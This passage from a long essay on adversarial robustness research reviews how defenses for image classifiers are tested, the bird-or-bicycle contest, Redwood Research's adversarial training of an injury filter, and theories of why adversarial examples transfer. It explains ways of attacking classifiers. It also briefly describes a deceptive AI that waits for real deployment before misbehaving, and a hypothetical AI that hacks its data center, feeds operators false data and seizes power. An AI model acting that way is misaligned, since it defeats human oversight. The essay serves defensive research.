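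Goodfellow disagreed with his coauthors on this point, and the paper prints his view separately. He argued that how often errors occur matters less for security than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and reuse them against other models. A designer should therefore estimate how often attackers will appear and choose a model accordingly. The figures above allow a rough comparison. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 model has 99.5% accuracy on clean images and 0% under attack, while the leader on RobustBench has 93.68% on clean images and 73.71% under attack. The robust model gives more right answers overall once attackers supply more than about 7% of the images. But this calculation assumes that all attackers keep their pixel changes within 8/255, which is the assumption in dispute.

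Defenders of the small-change problem can grant most of this and reply that robustness to small changes is necessary for robustness to larger ones. An attacker who may crop and redraw an image may also change its pixels slightly, so a classifier that fails against slight changes cannot be secure against anyone with more freedom. This argument holds for attackers who control the exact pixel values and can either compute gradients or transfer an attack from another model. It is weaker for someone with a can of spray paint, who could not make such precise changes.

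The problem is also useful as a measurable test case. Carlini says in his talk that "no one is going to turn cats into guacamole" for gain, but that the example matters because it points to something basic about how these models behave. A five-year-old can tell that the altered picture shows a cat. If thousands of papers have not produced a classifier that can do the same, even with an exact goal and automatic attacks to test against, claims to have solved less precisely defined problems deserve suspicion.

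This has held up well as a warning but less well as a plan for progress, because a system can meet a necessary condition without getting closer to the full goal. By 2018, Gilmer and colleagues had noted that the best solutions trained directly on the measure and did not seem to generalize. The digit network with the altered backgrounds is a clear example. They recommended that researchers either justify studying small changes as basic science or study attackers with more freedom, as a contest using pictures of birds and bicycles began to do later that year.

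### Learning how to test a defense

The years of broken defenses did produce a method for testing whether a defense works. Zhang and colleagues broke "Ensemble everything everywhere" using only existing techniques, and they think breaking a defense no longer takes new research ideas, just patience in applying the known ones.

Part of the method is to test the attack before trusting it. Zhang and colleagues used a test that rebuilds the final layer of the defended network so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example nearby. An adequate attack must then find one every time. The attack from the defense's original evaluation found one in only 60% of cases, so its failure against the real defense was weak evidence that the defense worked. Successful attacks need checking too. After Fort found the error, Zhang and colleagues had one program save the altered images to disk and a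 separate one measure the changes and run the untouched defense on them.

*Obfuscated Gradients* recommended counting an image as safe only if every attack fails on it. If one attack fools a network on half of the images and another fools it on the other half, each attack scored separately would leave the network with 50% accuracy, although an attacker who can try both succeeds on every image. Standard collections of attacks such as AutoAttack follow this rule, but they cannot replace an attack designed for the specific defense. Against "Ensemble everything everywhere" on CIFAR-100, AutoAttack succeeded 52% of the time and the tailored attack more than 85%.

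In 2020 Carlini complained that reviewers wanted defenses to work under every threat model with very high accuracy, and that papers promising this were wrong. He would rather designers claim a modest result against a restricted attacker and get it right.

None of this brings image classifiers near the standards of other security fields. In his lecture on the ICLR defenses, Carlini compared the attack success rates that cryptography and machine learning tolerate. Cryptographers design a cipher so that an attack succeeds with a probability of about 2⁻¹²⁸, and call it broken if someone raises that to 2⁻¹²⁷. In machine learning, a defense that fails half the time counts as good, and people call it broken when it fails every time.

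The method also depends on features of the small-change problem that other problems lack. Carlini says he can tell within two days whether a defense for image classifiers works. He does not believe anyone can do this for a language model, because there is no formula for whether an answer is harmful and text is made of separate words, which an attacker cannot adjust by small amounts along a gradient.

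## Two attempts at robustness to any input

If an attacker can submit any input, there may be no original image from which a tester can take the right answer. People then have to judge every attack, and the defender has to be ready for inputs that nobody has thought of. Two projects allowed attackers any input and tried to compensate by choosing a very easy task. One was a contest to build an image classifier that never mistakes a bird for a bicycle. The other was a filter meant to stop a story-writing model from ever describing an injury. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, coauthored the plan for the contest and later suggested the filter.

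### The bird-or-bicycle contest

Brown, Carlini and colleagues proposed the contest in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018), a few months after Gilmer and colleagues had criticized the small-change rules. They pointed out that the old rules exclude nearly everything an attacker could send. They estimated that even if each pixel value can change by up to 16/255, fewer than one in 10^4,494 possible images is close enough to a test photograph in ImageNet, a large standard collection, to be allowed. This figure exaggerates the gap because most of the excluded images look like static, but they also include every photograph that nobody has taken yet.

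The group wanted a task that people can do reliably on any picture and that ordinary machine learning does perfectly on ordinary photographs. The task also had to be too hard for a handwritten program, because they expected that contestants given a task like reversing a string of text would submit conventional programs that barely qualified as machine learning.

A defense in the contest labels each picture "bird" or "bicycle", or abstains. It may abstain on any attack and loses only if it makes a confident mistake, such as answering "bird" for a clear picture of a bicycle. A model that always abstained would never lose, so a defense also has to label at least 80% of a private set of clean pictures correctly, and it may abstain on the rest.

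The right to abstain makes the goal more modest than it sounds, because the defense only has to detect that a picture is strange. Even that is difficult. Networks often assign high confidence to their worst mistakes, so discarding low-confidence answers is not enough.

Attackers get the trained model, its code and the code that trained it. Each team may submit up to ten pictures a day, of any kind, and at least three people judge each one. Google Research's *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* explains that this human check lets attackers go beyond slightly modified test images. An attack does not count if any judge is unsure. The bird or bicycle has to be real, fully visible and at least half the size of the picture. A painting of a bird would fail, and so would a bicycle behind a bush, though a photorealistic computer rendering would pass.

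A single valid mistake would break a defense, so a network that gets a quarter of its images wrong under attack, like the leader on CIFAR-10, would be out at once. A new defense would also have to withstand every attack already submitted. Anyone who broke a defense within 90 days would win a small prize. The first defense to survive that long would win half of the prize pool, and the other half would go to successful attackers. The organizers had not yet decided the size of the pool.

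### The warm-up and what followed

Before opening the contest, the organizers ran a warm-up with three fixed attacks to test their software and make sure that someone could defend against at least those. One attack tries a grid of shifts and rotations and keeps any that the model misclassifies. The other two make small pixel changes without using the true gradient. SPSA estimates the gradient by comparing the model's outputs on slightly different images. The boundary attack uses only the model's chosen label and searches along the border between the two classes. An ordinary network, scored on the 80% of images it was most confident about, got 92.2% of the shifted and rotated images right, but only 1.6% of the SPSA images and 4.0% of the boundary attack images.

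Brown and colleagues expected that people would find uninteresting ways to beat fixed attacks, and they wrote one such defense in a few lines of code. The defense adds random noise to each image, which keeps moving the border that the boundary attack follows. It also rounds the model's output to 0 or 1, so SPSA has no differences to measure. Both attacks then fail, but the adversarial examples remain, as with several of the defenses that *Obfuscated Gradients* broke that year.

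In December 2019, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a network that scored 100% on clean images and on all three attacks, according to the contest's project page, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*. The entry's name suggests that they used adversarial training. Uesato was also the lead author of the paper that Brown and colleagues cite for SPSA. The organizers wrote that they were verifying the result and preparing to launch the full contest, but they seem never to have launched it. Their notice is still on the project page, and the code was last changed in September 2020, according to *unrestricted-adversarial-examples*, an entry in Good First Issue's directory of open-source projects.

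Qin and Uesato's perfect score in the warm-up may reflect real robustness to small changes and rotations, but it is not evidence about how their network would fare against an attacker who can choose any picture, which was the question behind the contest. They knew exactly which attacks the network would face, and no one competing for the prize ever searched for a bicycle that it would classify as a bird.

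### Redwood's injury filter

Redwood Research, a nonprofit founded in 2021 to work on AI safety, completed its own project and published the results. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) was motivated by future AI systems that could do irreparable damage with a single action, where good average performance offers little reassurance. The paper assumes that people could check any given output during training, but that checking every output in use would take too long or cost too much. A model would therefore have to learn to judge outputs itself, and adversarial training would have to find the cases it judged wrongly.

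The experiment uses a physical injury in a story, chosen arbitrarily, as a stand-in for a catastrophe. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters, the generator, reads three sentences of fan fiction and writes a fourth. A separate classifier with 304 million parameters reads all four and estimates the probability that the new sentence introduces an injury. If the estimate is too high, the system discards the sentence and the generator writes another, until the classifier accepts one.

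An injury meant any harm to a person or animal at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, including illness and death. A sentence also counted if it only implied an injury, or if it revealed that an earlier injury was worse than it had seemed. Contractors could label a case "unsure", and the team trained the classifier to treat those cases as injuries. The bird-or-bicycle contest instead discarded any picture on which a judge hesitated.

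The stories were less varied than the team intended. Early in the project, the team had sorted its archive alphabetically and taken the first part, so the generator had learned mostly from fan fiction about Alex Rider, a teenage spy. Filan asked about this mistake in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, a podcast interview with the paper's lead author. Ziegler agreed that the tests on ordinary stories might cover only a particular kind of injury.

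### How the attackers worked

The first classifier learned from about 166,000 labeled examples, none of which were attacks. Contractors then tried to fool it by writing an opening and a continuation that clearly contained an injury but the classifier scored below 5%. They could see the score change as they typed. They produced 1,492 examples, and the team retrained the classifier partway through so that later examples would have to differ from earlier ones.

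Because checking an example is faster than inventing one, the team had GPT-3, a much larger language model, paraphrase the handwritten attacks. They kept the paraphrases that still fooled the classifier and asked people to label them. This added 12,514 examples, about a fifth of which were injurious.

For the last round, the team built a rewriting tool. A contractor started with a passage that already contained an injury and changed it until the classifier's score fell low enough, while keeping the injury. The tool highlighted the words that affected the score most. Clicking a word opened a list of plausible replacements, sorted by how far each would lower the score. In one fight scene, the list included "katana", "scythe" and "hammer". In one successful rewrite, a swordsman glares at his trouser leg "as the gray homespun fabric darkened from inside". This round added 4,904 examples to the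 training data.

In an informal trial, one contractor found an adversarial example every 20 minutes with the list of replacements and one every three and a half hours without it. From later experiments, the team estimated that the tools gave about a twofold advantage for the kind of examples the contractors were finding, and thought the advantage would be larger for more blatant failures.

Contractors could write any continuation, including ones that the generator would almost never produce. Ziegler and colleagues allowed this partly for convenience and partly to find gaps in the filter that the current generator would never use. A future system trying to get something past its filter would look for such gaps.

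### The strict threshold

For the finished system, the team made the classifier far more cautious than it had been during the attacks. They asked contractors to compare the quality of filtered and unfiltered sentences, with a score of 50% meaning that filtering had not reduced quality. They then found the strictest threshold at which they could still be confident that the score was above 48%. This threshold was around 0.2%, so the system rejected any sentence that the classifier gave more than about a 1 in 500 chance of containing an injury. At this setting, the classifiers rejected roughly 30% of random examples, and the quality score was still about 49%.

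The team could be strict with little loss of quality because a story can continue in many ways that are about equally good. Filan contrasted this with the board game Go, where a player has to find one of a few winning moves. Ziegler agreed that the team probably could not have been so strict on a task like that without a real loss of quality.

To measure the result, the team collected 100,033 new examples from ordinary stories, of which people labeled 2,447 injurious. A simple count of the injuries that the classifier missed would be misleading, because the system gets more chances to make a mistake on violent stories. Suppose that 95% of the generator's continuations of a battle scene contain an injury, and that the classifier misses one injury in a thousand but accepts every harmless continuation. Out of 1,000 continuations, it would accept 50 harmless ones and, on average, 0.95 injurious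 ones, so about one accepted continuation in 54 would contain an injury. To correct for this, Ziegler and colleagues generated 100 more continuations of each prompt, estimated the share that the classifier would accept, and gave more weight to prompts with a low share.

| Training data | Threshold | Injuries missed, of 2,447 | Estimated failure rate after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stories only | 0.174% | 2 | 0.0030% |
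| Handwritten attacks added | 0.208% | 3 | 0.0049% |
| Paraphrases added | 0.174% | 2 | 0.0034% |
| Tool-assisted rewrites added | 0.18% | 2 | 0.0022% |

Without a filter, about 2.4% of the sentences contained an injury. The first classifier, which had never trained on an attack, reduced that rate about 800-fold. Three rounds of adversarial training then made no measurable difference, because each estimate rests on two or three missed sentences. Some of those sentences were debatable. In one, a character hears that he looked unwell the last time someone saw him, which might mean he was hurt or drunk.

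The paper's most impressive number therefore came from the strict threshold, which left almost no failures for measuring anything else. One reader suggested choosing a task where wrongly rejecting a sentence also does harm. That would require a looser threshold, and the extra errors would make any improvement easier to see. This might have helped, but the team still found no meaningful difference between the four classifiers on ordinary stories at looser thresholds.

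Adversarial training made the classifier harder to attack deliberately. Contractors using the rewriting tool took about 13 minutes to find a failure in the first classifier and 26 minutes in the last. The last classifier also resisted most of the attacks built against earlier ones, while attacks built against it worked nearly as well on the earlier classifiers. Adversarial training evidently fixed some weaknesses without creating many new ones.

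Ziegler told Filan that the two kinds of test loosely match two ways in which a deceptive AI system might misbehave. The tests on ordinary stories relate to the danger that it might fail at random, so rarely that nobody would notice during training. The attacks relate to the danger that it might wait to misbehave until it saw a clear sign that it was in real use. Adversarial training had no detectable effect on the failure rate on ordinary stories, and the attacker needed 13 more minutes to make the system fail.

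### The team takes back its tone

Redwood announced these results as progress. One reader, who had hoped the method would make attacks many orders of magnitude harder and not just twice as hard, soon asked whether it had worked. In the interview, Ziegler called the results "a little bit disappointing". In September 2022 the team wrote that their announcement had been too positive and had misled people about how much they had accomplished.

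They had set out to build a system that, as far as they could tell, never produced an injury. But they still found failures when they sampled at random, adversarial training had not lowered the failure rate, and some of the remaining failures were blatant.

A follow-up test showed that the classifier had hardly learned from its roughly 6,000 adversarial examples. The team replaced the strict threshold with an ordinary one of 50% and ran the classifier on tool-assisted rewrites held out of training. It classified more than 99% of them as harmless, although 79% of the rewrites in the training set were labeled "injurious". The extra resistance to attack must have come from scores that rose slightly but stayed very low, not from the classifier learning to recognize injuries in these sentences.

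After the paper appeared, a team member also used the rewriting tools to look for a worse failure and found one in about 40 minutes. It opens with a couple talking quietly about flowers and a walk in the garden. The next sentence begins "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly" and continues with unrelated phrases about patrol vehicles and nighttime spying. The classifier gave this a 0.10% chance of containing an injury, low enough to pass. The generator would hardly ever write such a sentence, but the project aimed to handle any input, and any person would easily recognize the injury.

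Another reader gave the same passage to GPT-3, which missed the injury when asked directly but found it when told to go through the text step by step. The team replied that this was unsurprising because the attack had targeted a different model. Testing GPT-3 on an old attack does not answer the important question, which is how easily someone with the same tools could find a failure in GPT-3.

### What the team thought had gone wrong

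The team first blamed the training examples. They had told contractors to push the score as low as possible while keeping the injury, and the easiest way to do that was to make the injury hard to spot. In one typical example, a woman who has just cut someone's throat with difficulty remarks that somebody else made it look easy the day before, which implies an earlier injury only indirectly. A classifier trained on thousands of such cases learns to judge borderline injuries but may still miss a blatant one, such as an exploding eye. The team thought they should have rewarded contractors for finding the most blatant failures possible.

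Ziegler suggested a related change in the interview. He would test the system against a narrow definition of catastrophe but train it to avoid a wider set of cases, which would leave a margin of safety. The project had used its broad definition for both, so the classifier was also graded on the ambiguous cases.

They also thought they had retrained the classifier too rarely, as they did so only once while contractors were using the rewriting tool. Many contractors found a simple trick and kept using it, since nothing forced them to look for another. With many small rounds of retraining, the classifier might have learned to catch each trick soon after it appeared.

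This problem also casts doubt on the measured gains. The team suspected that the classifier had partly learned to be wary of the rewriting tool's style, without becoming more robust to anything else. The test could not rule this out, because its attackers used the same tool as the attackers in training. The team expected that more rounds would have forced contractors to write attacks that looked just like ordinary stories, which the classifier could have caught only by recognizing the injuries. The doubling from 13 to 26 minutes is therefore good evidence about this one attack but weak evidence about others.

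Adversarial training also requires someone to produce an actual failing input, a limit that more rounds would not remove. Ziegler and colleagues imagine a model that misbehaves whenever a standard scrambling function turns its input into a binary number starting with 80 zeros. Someone who studied the model's weights might discover this rule and know that the model was unsafe. But finding an input that triggers it would take about 2^80 tries, so they could not give the training process a single example. In the terms used earlier, they would know the failure mechanism without having an exploit. The paper proposes looking for "relaxed" forms of adversarial training that could learn from a description of the failure, but does not develop one.

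### Failures that require competence

The team's last criticism was that the task required their classifier to recognize every way a sentence can imply an injury, so it could fail simply because it did not understand a scene. One commenter's example was "his mitochondria were liberated", which describes an injury only to someone who knows some biology. A larger model would catch more of these cases and score higher, but that would teach researchers little about the danger they had in mind, a capable system that does something harmful on purpose.

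They proposed to study catastrophes that a system can cause only if it is competent. Their example was an AI system that hacks into the data center where it runs, feeds its operators false data so that everything looks normal, and goes on to take power away from people. A system can't do all that by accident, and any system skilled enough to do it can avoid the catastrophe by not acting. The team gave this as one of their main reasons for optimism about making advanced AI safe.

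The injury task would need two changes to resemble this. Only injuries described vividly in the new sentence would count, and the finished product would be the generator, trained not to write such sentences, instead of a separate classifier. Even a weak generator would be almost perfectly safe, because random words rarely describe an injury vividly, whereas a weak classifier often lets injuries through. To fail, a generator would have to learn how people write about injuries, and it could presumably use what it learned to avoid writing about them. Even so, Ziegler told Filan that a narrower definition of injury would not make failures as deliberate as the ones he worried about, and that the task would have to change further.

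This distinction is useful because it separates errors that should become rarer as models improve from errors that might become more dangerous. It also explains why a better score on the original task might not have meant much. The accompanying optimism is harder to justify, because a system that could avoid a harmful action will not necessarily do so on every input. One reader asked what "the right incentives" for such a system would be, and answering that is most of the problem. Jailbreaks show the difficulty, since a model that gives accurate help with a dangerous task has the knowledge to recognize what it is doing and still does it. The team left the question open, saying it would be interesting to see whether things worked out so well in practice.

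### Two ambitious goals at once

A group of anonymous critics later argued that the project's failure should have surprised no one, because hundreds or even thousands of researchers had spent almost a decade on defenses that failed, usually against attackers with far less freedom. They thought the team could have saved much of the time and money by reviewing earlier work more thoroughly and getting more advice from specialists. Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, replied that the team had reviewed the literature and talked to relevant experts at the start. He agreed that the team had made important mistakes but did not accept that it had misunderstood the state of the field.

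Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley who advised Redwood on the work that came next, also disagreed with the critics. He argued that any ambitious project that fails looks doomed in hindsight, and said people had told him that several of his own successful projects would fail. He thought Redwood had picked an interesting problem but had taken too long to notice that its methods were not working. The critics answered that they objected only to starting on the problem without a new idea, not to the problem itself.

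Steinhardt's more specific complaint was that the project tried at once to withstand an unrestricted attacker and to prevent a kind of failure that only people can define, unlike the exact mathematical limits in most research on image classifiers. He considered each goal worthwhile and about as ambitious as it should be. But as he recalled, Redwood cared mainly about the first and had added the second somewhat arbitrarily. He would have started with the simplest task that allowed any input and left human-defined failures for later.

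Ziegler had given Filan two reasons for the second goal. The failures that worry people in real systems have no formal definition, so researchers will have to deal with human judgment at some point. If a program can recognize every failure, researchers may also be tempted to run it millions of times during training, and a method that relies on this would be useless when a person has to make each check. These are good reasons to study human-defined failures eventually, but they do not show that the first experiment on unrestricted attackers had to include them. Including them meant that people had to label the data, which slowed the collection of attacks and limited the rounds of training. The broad definition also filled the data with borderline cases, and when the classifier failed, it was often unclear whether the attack had worked or the classifier had misunderstood the story.

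The bird-or-bicycle contest combined the same two goals but controlled the second more tightly. Its judges had only two objects to recognize and threw out anything doubtful, so a confident mistake would have been hard to dispute. Ziegler and colleagues, by contrast, acknowledge that two of the four missed injuries they list could be read differently. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, still accepted the injury paper. Steinhardt's impression was that the reviewers most liked having humans define failure and cared less about the unrestricted attacker, which mattered more to Redwood.

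The team also said they had not shown that adversarial training cannot make a model robust to every input. To show that, they would have had to apply it well and still see it fail. They had used a small model that did not fit its adversarial examples, trained it mostly on borderline cases and rarely updated it, and any of these might explain the outcome. They concluded only that nobody should expect to achieve robustness in a hard setting easily, "while making lots of mistakes", and that the project gave little evidence about easier settings or better-executed attempts.

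Next, much as Steinhardt recommended, they switched to simple tasks in which a short program could recognize a catastrophe but the attacker could still submit anything. Without contractors to wait for, they could run many more experiments on the questions the first project had left open. They wanted to know whether a model has to train on the worst failures to resist them, how often it needs updating, and which automatic searches find failures in language models. Redwood's interpretability team, which studied the internal workings of models, also examined some of the trained networks, and Ziegler mentioned very early results in which the team's findings had led to new attacks.

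After several months, the team had made less progress than they wanted and gave up this line of work. Steinhardt thought they should have been able to decide this within one or two months. He attributed part of the delay to not knowing the earlier research well enough. For example, they were stuck for a few weeks on what turned out to be a standard problem with gradients.

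## Image-classifier failures that transfer and failures people can describe

The bird-or-bicycle contest and Redwood's injury filter project both relied on people to judge whether an attack had worked, but neither established whether the successful attacks had a common cause. Image classifiers are better suited to investigating this, because researchers can run attacks on them automatically and retrain them many times under different conditions.

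An attack that transfers to other models hints at a shared cause, and so does one that a person can describe well enough to predict new failures. These two properties often don't occur together, so developers can't rely on finding the most widely shared weaknesses by looking for ones that make sense to people.

### Features that predict labels but break easily

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples arise and transfer because different networks learn the same fragile patterns from the data. These patterns help the networks label ordinary images correctly, but a small change to the pixels can reverse them.

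They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, such as how furry the image looks. They shift and scale each feature so that it averages zero over the data and has a standard deviation of 1. With two classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ,

where E is the average over images and their labels. The feature then tends to have the same sign as the label. It is γ-robustly useful if

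E[ min over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ,

where Δ(x) is the set of changes the attacker may make to image x. For each image the attacker picks the change that pushes the feature furthest toward the wrong sign, and a robust feature still agrees with the label on average. A useful but non-robust feature meets the first condition with a ρ clearly above zero and fails the second for every γ from zero up.

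An invented example shows why a classifier would depend on such features. Suppose it tells cats (+1) from dogs (−1) by two measurements. Measurement a averages 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. Measurement b averages only 0.1 and −0.1, but its standard deviation is 0.05, so it separates the classes better. After scaling, a is 0.71-useful and b is 0.89-useful. If an attacker can move the measurements by a straight-line distance of up to 0.2, the value for a falls to 0.57 and the value for b falls to −0.89, so on average b now indicates the wrong animal.

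Ordinary training rewards only accuracy. If the measurements are independent and normally distributed, the most accurate rule is to compute a + 40b and answer "cat" when the total is above zero. This rule is right on 98.7% of clean images and 9% of attacked ones. A rule that gives b much less weight, such as a + 0.4b, is right on 85% of clean images and about 80% of attacked ones.

Ilyas and colleagues proved that, in the general case of two normally distributed classes, adversarial training has the same effect as overestimating how much the data vary, which mostly lowers the weight on directions like b. This would also explain why adversarially trained networks do worse on clean images, since the training makes them ignore information that predicts the label.

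### Training on images that look mislabeled

The theory needs evidence that real photographs contain such features, and Ilyas and colleagues designed an experiment to provide it. They used a gradient attack on an ordinary network to alter each training image slightly toward another label, then gave the image that label. A photograph of a dog, for example, would still look like a dog to a person but would be labeled "frog". They then trained a new network from scratch on these images and tested it on normal images with the correct labels.

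They did this in two ways. In one version they chose each new label at random, so the visible contents of the images were almost unrelated to the labels. In the other they changed labels by a fixed rule, such as labeling every dog a frog, so the visible contents pointed reliably to the wrong answer. They used CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with fewer, broader classes.

| Training images | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 test images | Accuracy on normal Restricted ImageNet test images |
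|---|---|---|
| Normal images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, labels changed by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The network classified 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, while guessing would score 10%. If it had learned from the visible contents under the fixed rule, it would have called nearly every dog in the test a frog and scored close to zero. The tiny alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of frogs, although a person sees nothing froglike in the altered dogs.

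Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove these patterns from the data. For each training image, they adjusted an unrelated image until the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network responded to it as it had to the training image. The adjusted image then contained the features that the robust network used, while everything else in it came from the unrelated image and did not help predict the label. A new network trained on these images in the ordinary way, without any attacks, was accurate and fairly robust on normal test images. When they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the adversarially trained one, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness. Both new networks were trained the same way, so the difference in robustness must have come from the data.

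To connect this to transfer, they trained five network designs on the altered images with the fixed rule. The designs that scored higher on normal test images were also fooled more often by the original attacks. This is expected if an attack transfers when two networks have learned the same fragile features.

### Leaked clues and attacks that do not transfer

The mislabeled images could also have taught the network something in a less interesting way. An attack that pushes a dog toward "frog" might make the picture very slightly greener. Green is a robust clue that people can see, but this trace would be too faint for them to notice. When the labels are otherwise random, learning even a faint trace helps the network, because no stronger clue contradicts it.

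Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much of this leakage had occurred. He trained a simple linear model on only ten features that he could prove were robust. With the random labels, it scored 23.5% on normal CIFAR-10 images, well above the 10% expected from guessing. (Goh compares this with a total of 88%, but that is the ImageNet result. The matching CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%.) A more complex model might have found more leakage. With the fixed rule, the linear model scored 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, because any leaked clues were too weak to outweigh the visible contents, which pointed to the wrong label. The 43.7% result for the fixed rule is therefore less striking but more trustworthy, and Goh agreed that fragile features plausibly account for most of it.

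Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some attacks do not use shared features at all. He trained ten extra networks on the same task and searched for changes that fooled the target network without fooling the others. In symbols, the attack minimizes

L(f, x, target label) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, true label),

where f is the network under attack, the fᵢ are the ten others, and L is the loss. The second term penalizes any change that would also move the other networks away from the right answer.

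With changes of at most 8/255 per pixel value, these attacks fooled the target network 98.6% of the time, nearly as often as the standard attack. But they fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the standard attack. Nakkiran then repeated the mislabeling experiment with the fixed rule. A network trained on images from the standard attack labeled 23.7% of normal test images correctly, compared with 2.5% for a network trained on images from his attack. The second network gave the deliberately wrong label 76% of the time. It had learned from the visible contents of the images, presumably because the alterations contained nothing else useful for predicting the labels.

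He also built a task with no fragile features for a network to learn. Every image is almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with a little noise in the pixels, and one label in ten is wrong. A simple rule based on brightness withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel value, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. A standard network was also robust after a single pass through the data. But when Nakkiran kept training the network until it had memorized the wrong labels, changes of 0.01 flipped its classification of almost every test image.

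Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that they had meant that fixing a network's flaws, such as overfitting, would not be enough to remove adversarial examples, not that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's attacks fit their account of transfer, since the attacks that did not transfer were also the ones from which a new network could learn nothing.

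The title of their original paper claims more than this, but the narrower position holds up well. An ordinary search for an attack finds shared features by default, whereas Nakkiran had to add a special term to avoid them. How much the distinction matters depends on the attacker. Someone with white-box access can use either kind of weakness, so a network without fragile features could still fail. An attacker without that access depends on transfer, and therefore mainly on shared features.

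### Which features networks share

Tests of targeted attacks, which aim for one chosen wrong label, suggest that ordinary networks do not all learn the same fragile features, though that would be the simplest explanation of these experiments. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon altered 1,000 ImageNet photographs by up to 16/255 per pixel value to fool a ResNet50 network, then tested the altered photographs on other networks. They compared an ordinary ResNet50 with versions adversarially trained against changes of different sizes, measured by straight-line distance.

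| Network that received the attack | Built on an ordinary network | Built on a slightly robust network (0.1) | Built on a more robust network (1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, an older convolutional design | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| ViT, a transformer | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP, a transformer trained on images with captions | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

An attack built on an ordinary network hardly ever made CLIP give the chosen label. Building the attack on a network with a little adversarial training made it many times more successful, even though such training is meant to make networks harder to fool. Springer and colleagues think that an ordinary network relies partly on very fragile features that few other networks share. Slight robustness removes those and leaves features that every network they tested seems to use. Too much robustness also removes some of the shared features, and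 attacks on ordinary convolutional networks become less successful again.

An earlier paper, *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), suggests what the shared features might be. An ordinary network may respond to small patterns that mean nothing to people but usually occur together with larger patterns that people recognize. An attack can then add just the small pattern. If this is right, the fragile features are partly connected to the readable ones, and a description of the readable pattern would be at least a partial guide to where the network is vulnerable.

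### Features packed into the same neurons

A rival account attributes the weakness more to how a network stores its features than to the features themselves. A network may need to track many more features than a layer has dimensions (the number of values it holds). It can do so through superposition, giving each feature a direction in the space of the layer's values. These directions cannot all be at right angles because they outnumber the dimensions, so reading one feature picks up a little of the others.

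*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), discusses the smallest case of superposition, with two features in a single dimension. A network could store feature A as a positive number and feature B as a negative one, so that the stored value is A − B. If the two rarely occur together, the network can recover both almost perfectly. But suppose A is 1 in an image and an attacker adds 0.6 of B. The stored value falls to 0.4, and the network registers A as weak and B as absent, although A has not changed.

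In a larger network, an attacker can combine many small overlaps. Suppose one feature overlaps with 50 others, each by a factor of 0.1, and the attacker raises each of the 50 by 0.05. The network's reading of the first feature changes by 50 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.25, which is five times the change to any one of the 50. Ordinary images rarely cause this, because each contains only a few features. This mechanism would also explain why adversarial changes look like noise, since the 50 features may have nothing in common except their overlap with the first feature.

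Shi and colleagues point out that superposition is not the same as features sharing neurons, though people often describe it that way. A neuron can respond to several features even when all the features' directions are at right angles to each other, if those directions don't line up with individual neurons. The overlap between directions is what matters to an attacker.

Elhage and colleagues first tested the idea in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), using small networks that compress artificial features and then reconstruct them. As superposition formed, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable to attack, and vulnerability closely tracked the number of features per dimension. But they increased superposition by making the features rarer, which also changed the test data.

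Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, repeated the experiment with stronger attacks and also tested the opposite direction. Their networks stored 100 features in 20 dimensions. Adversarial training made the networks less vulnerable and reduced superposition, even when the data stayed the same. The overlaps between features were about twice as large in the ordinary networks as in the robust ones. A result that fit less neatly was that vulnerability dropped for a while when the features settled into opposite pairs, as in the example of A and B, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

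Nobody knows the full list of features in a real image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis had to measure superposition indirectly. They used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rebuild a layer's values from a small number of learned directions. These worked better on adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers than on ordinary ones, which Gorton and Lewis took as a sign of less superposition. They could think of no other explanation, but the account of Ilyas and colleagues seems to offer one. If adversarial training makes a network stop using fragile features, there is less in each layer to rebuild, whether or not the features overlapped. In another measurement, a strong attack increased the number of active directions in the last group of layers from 126 to 351. This shows that attacks disturb many features at once, but not that they succeed because features overlap.

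Gorton and Lewis say they could not change superposition in a real network and observe the effect on its robustness. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) came closer in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* by forcing networks to compress.

Their simplest task gives a network several groups of numbers and asks which group has the largest total. The right answer is easy to compute after any change, so they could tell a real adversarial example from a change that altered the correct answer. The network had to pass everything through a layer with fewer dimensions than there were groups. If wⱼ and wₖ are the directions the network uses to read off groups j and k, and W is the matrix that compresses the input, the best attack from j to k changes the input in proportion to

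Wᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ).

Every input, including those that belong to neither group, therefore changes according to how much its direction overlaps with the difference between the two groups. The attacks that gradient search found matched this formula closely, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. In a linear network like this one, a gradient attack almost has to match the formula, because the formula is the gradient of the difference between the two scores.

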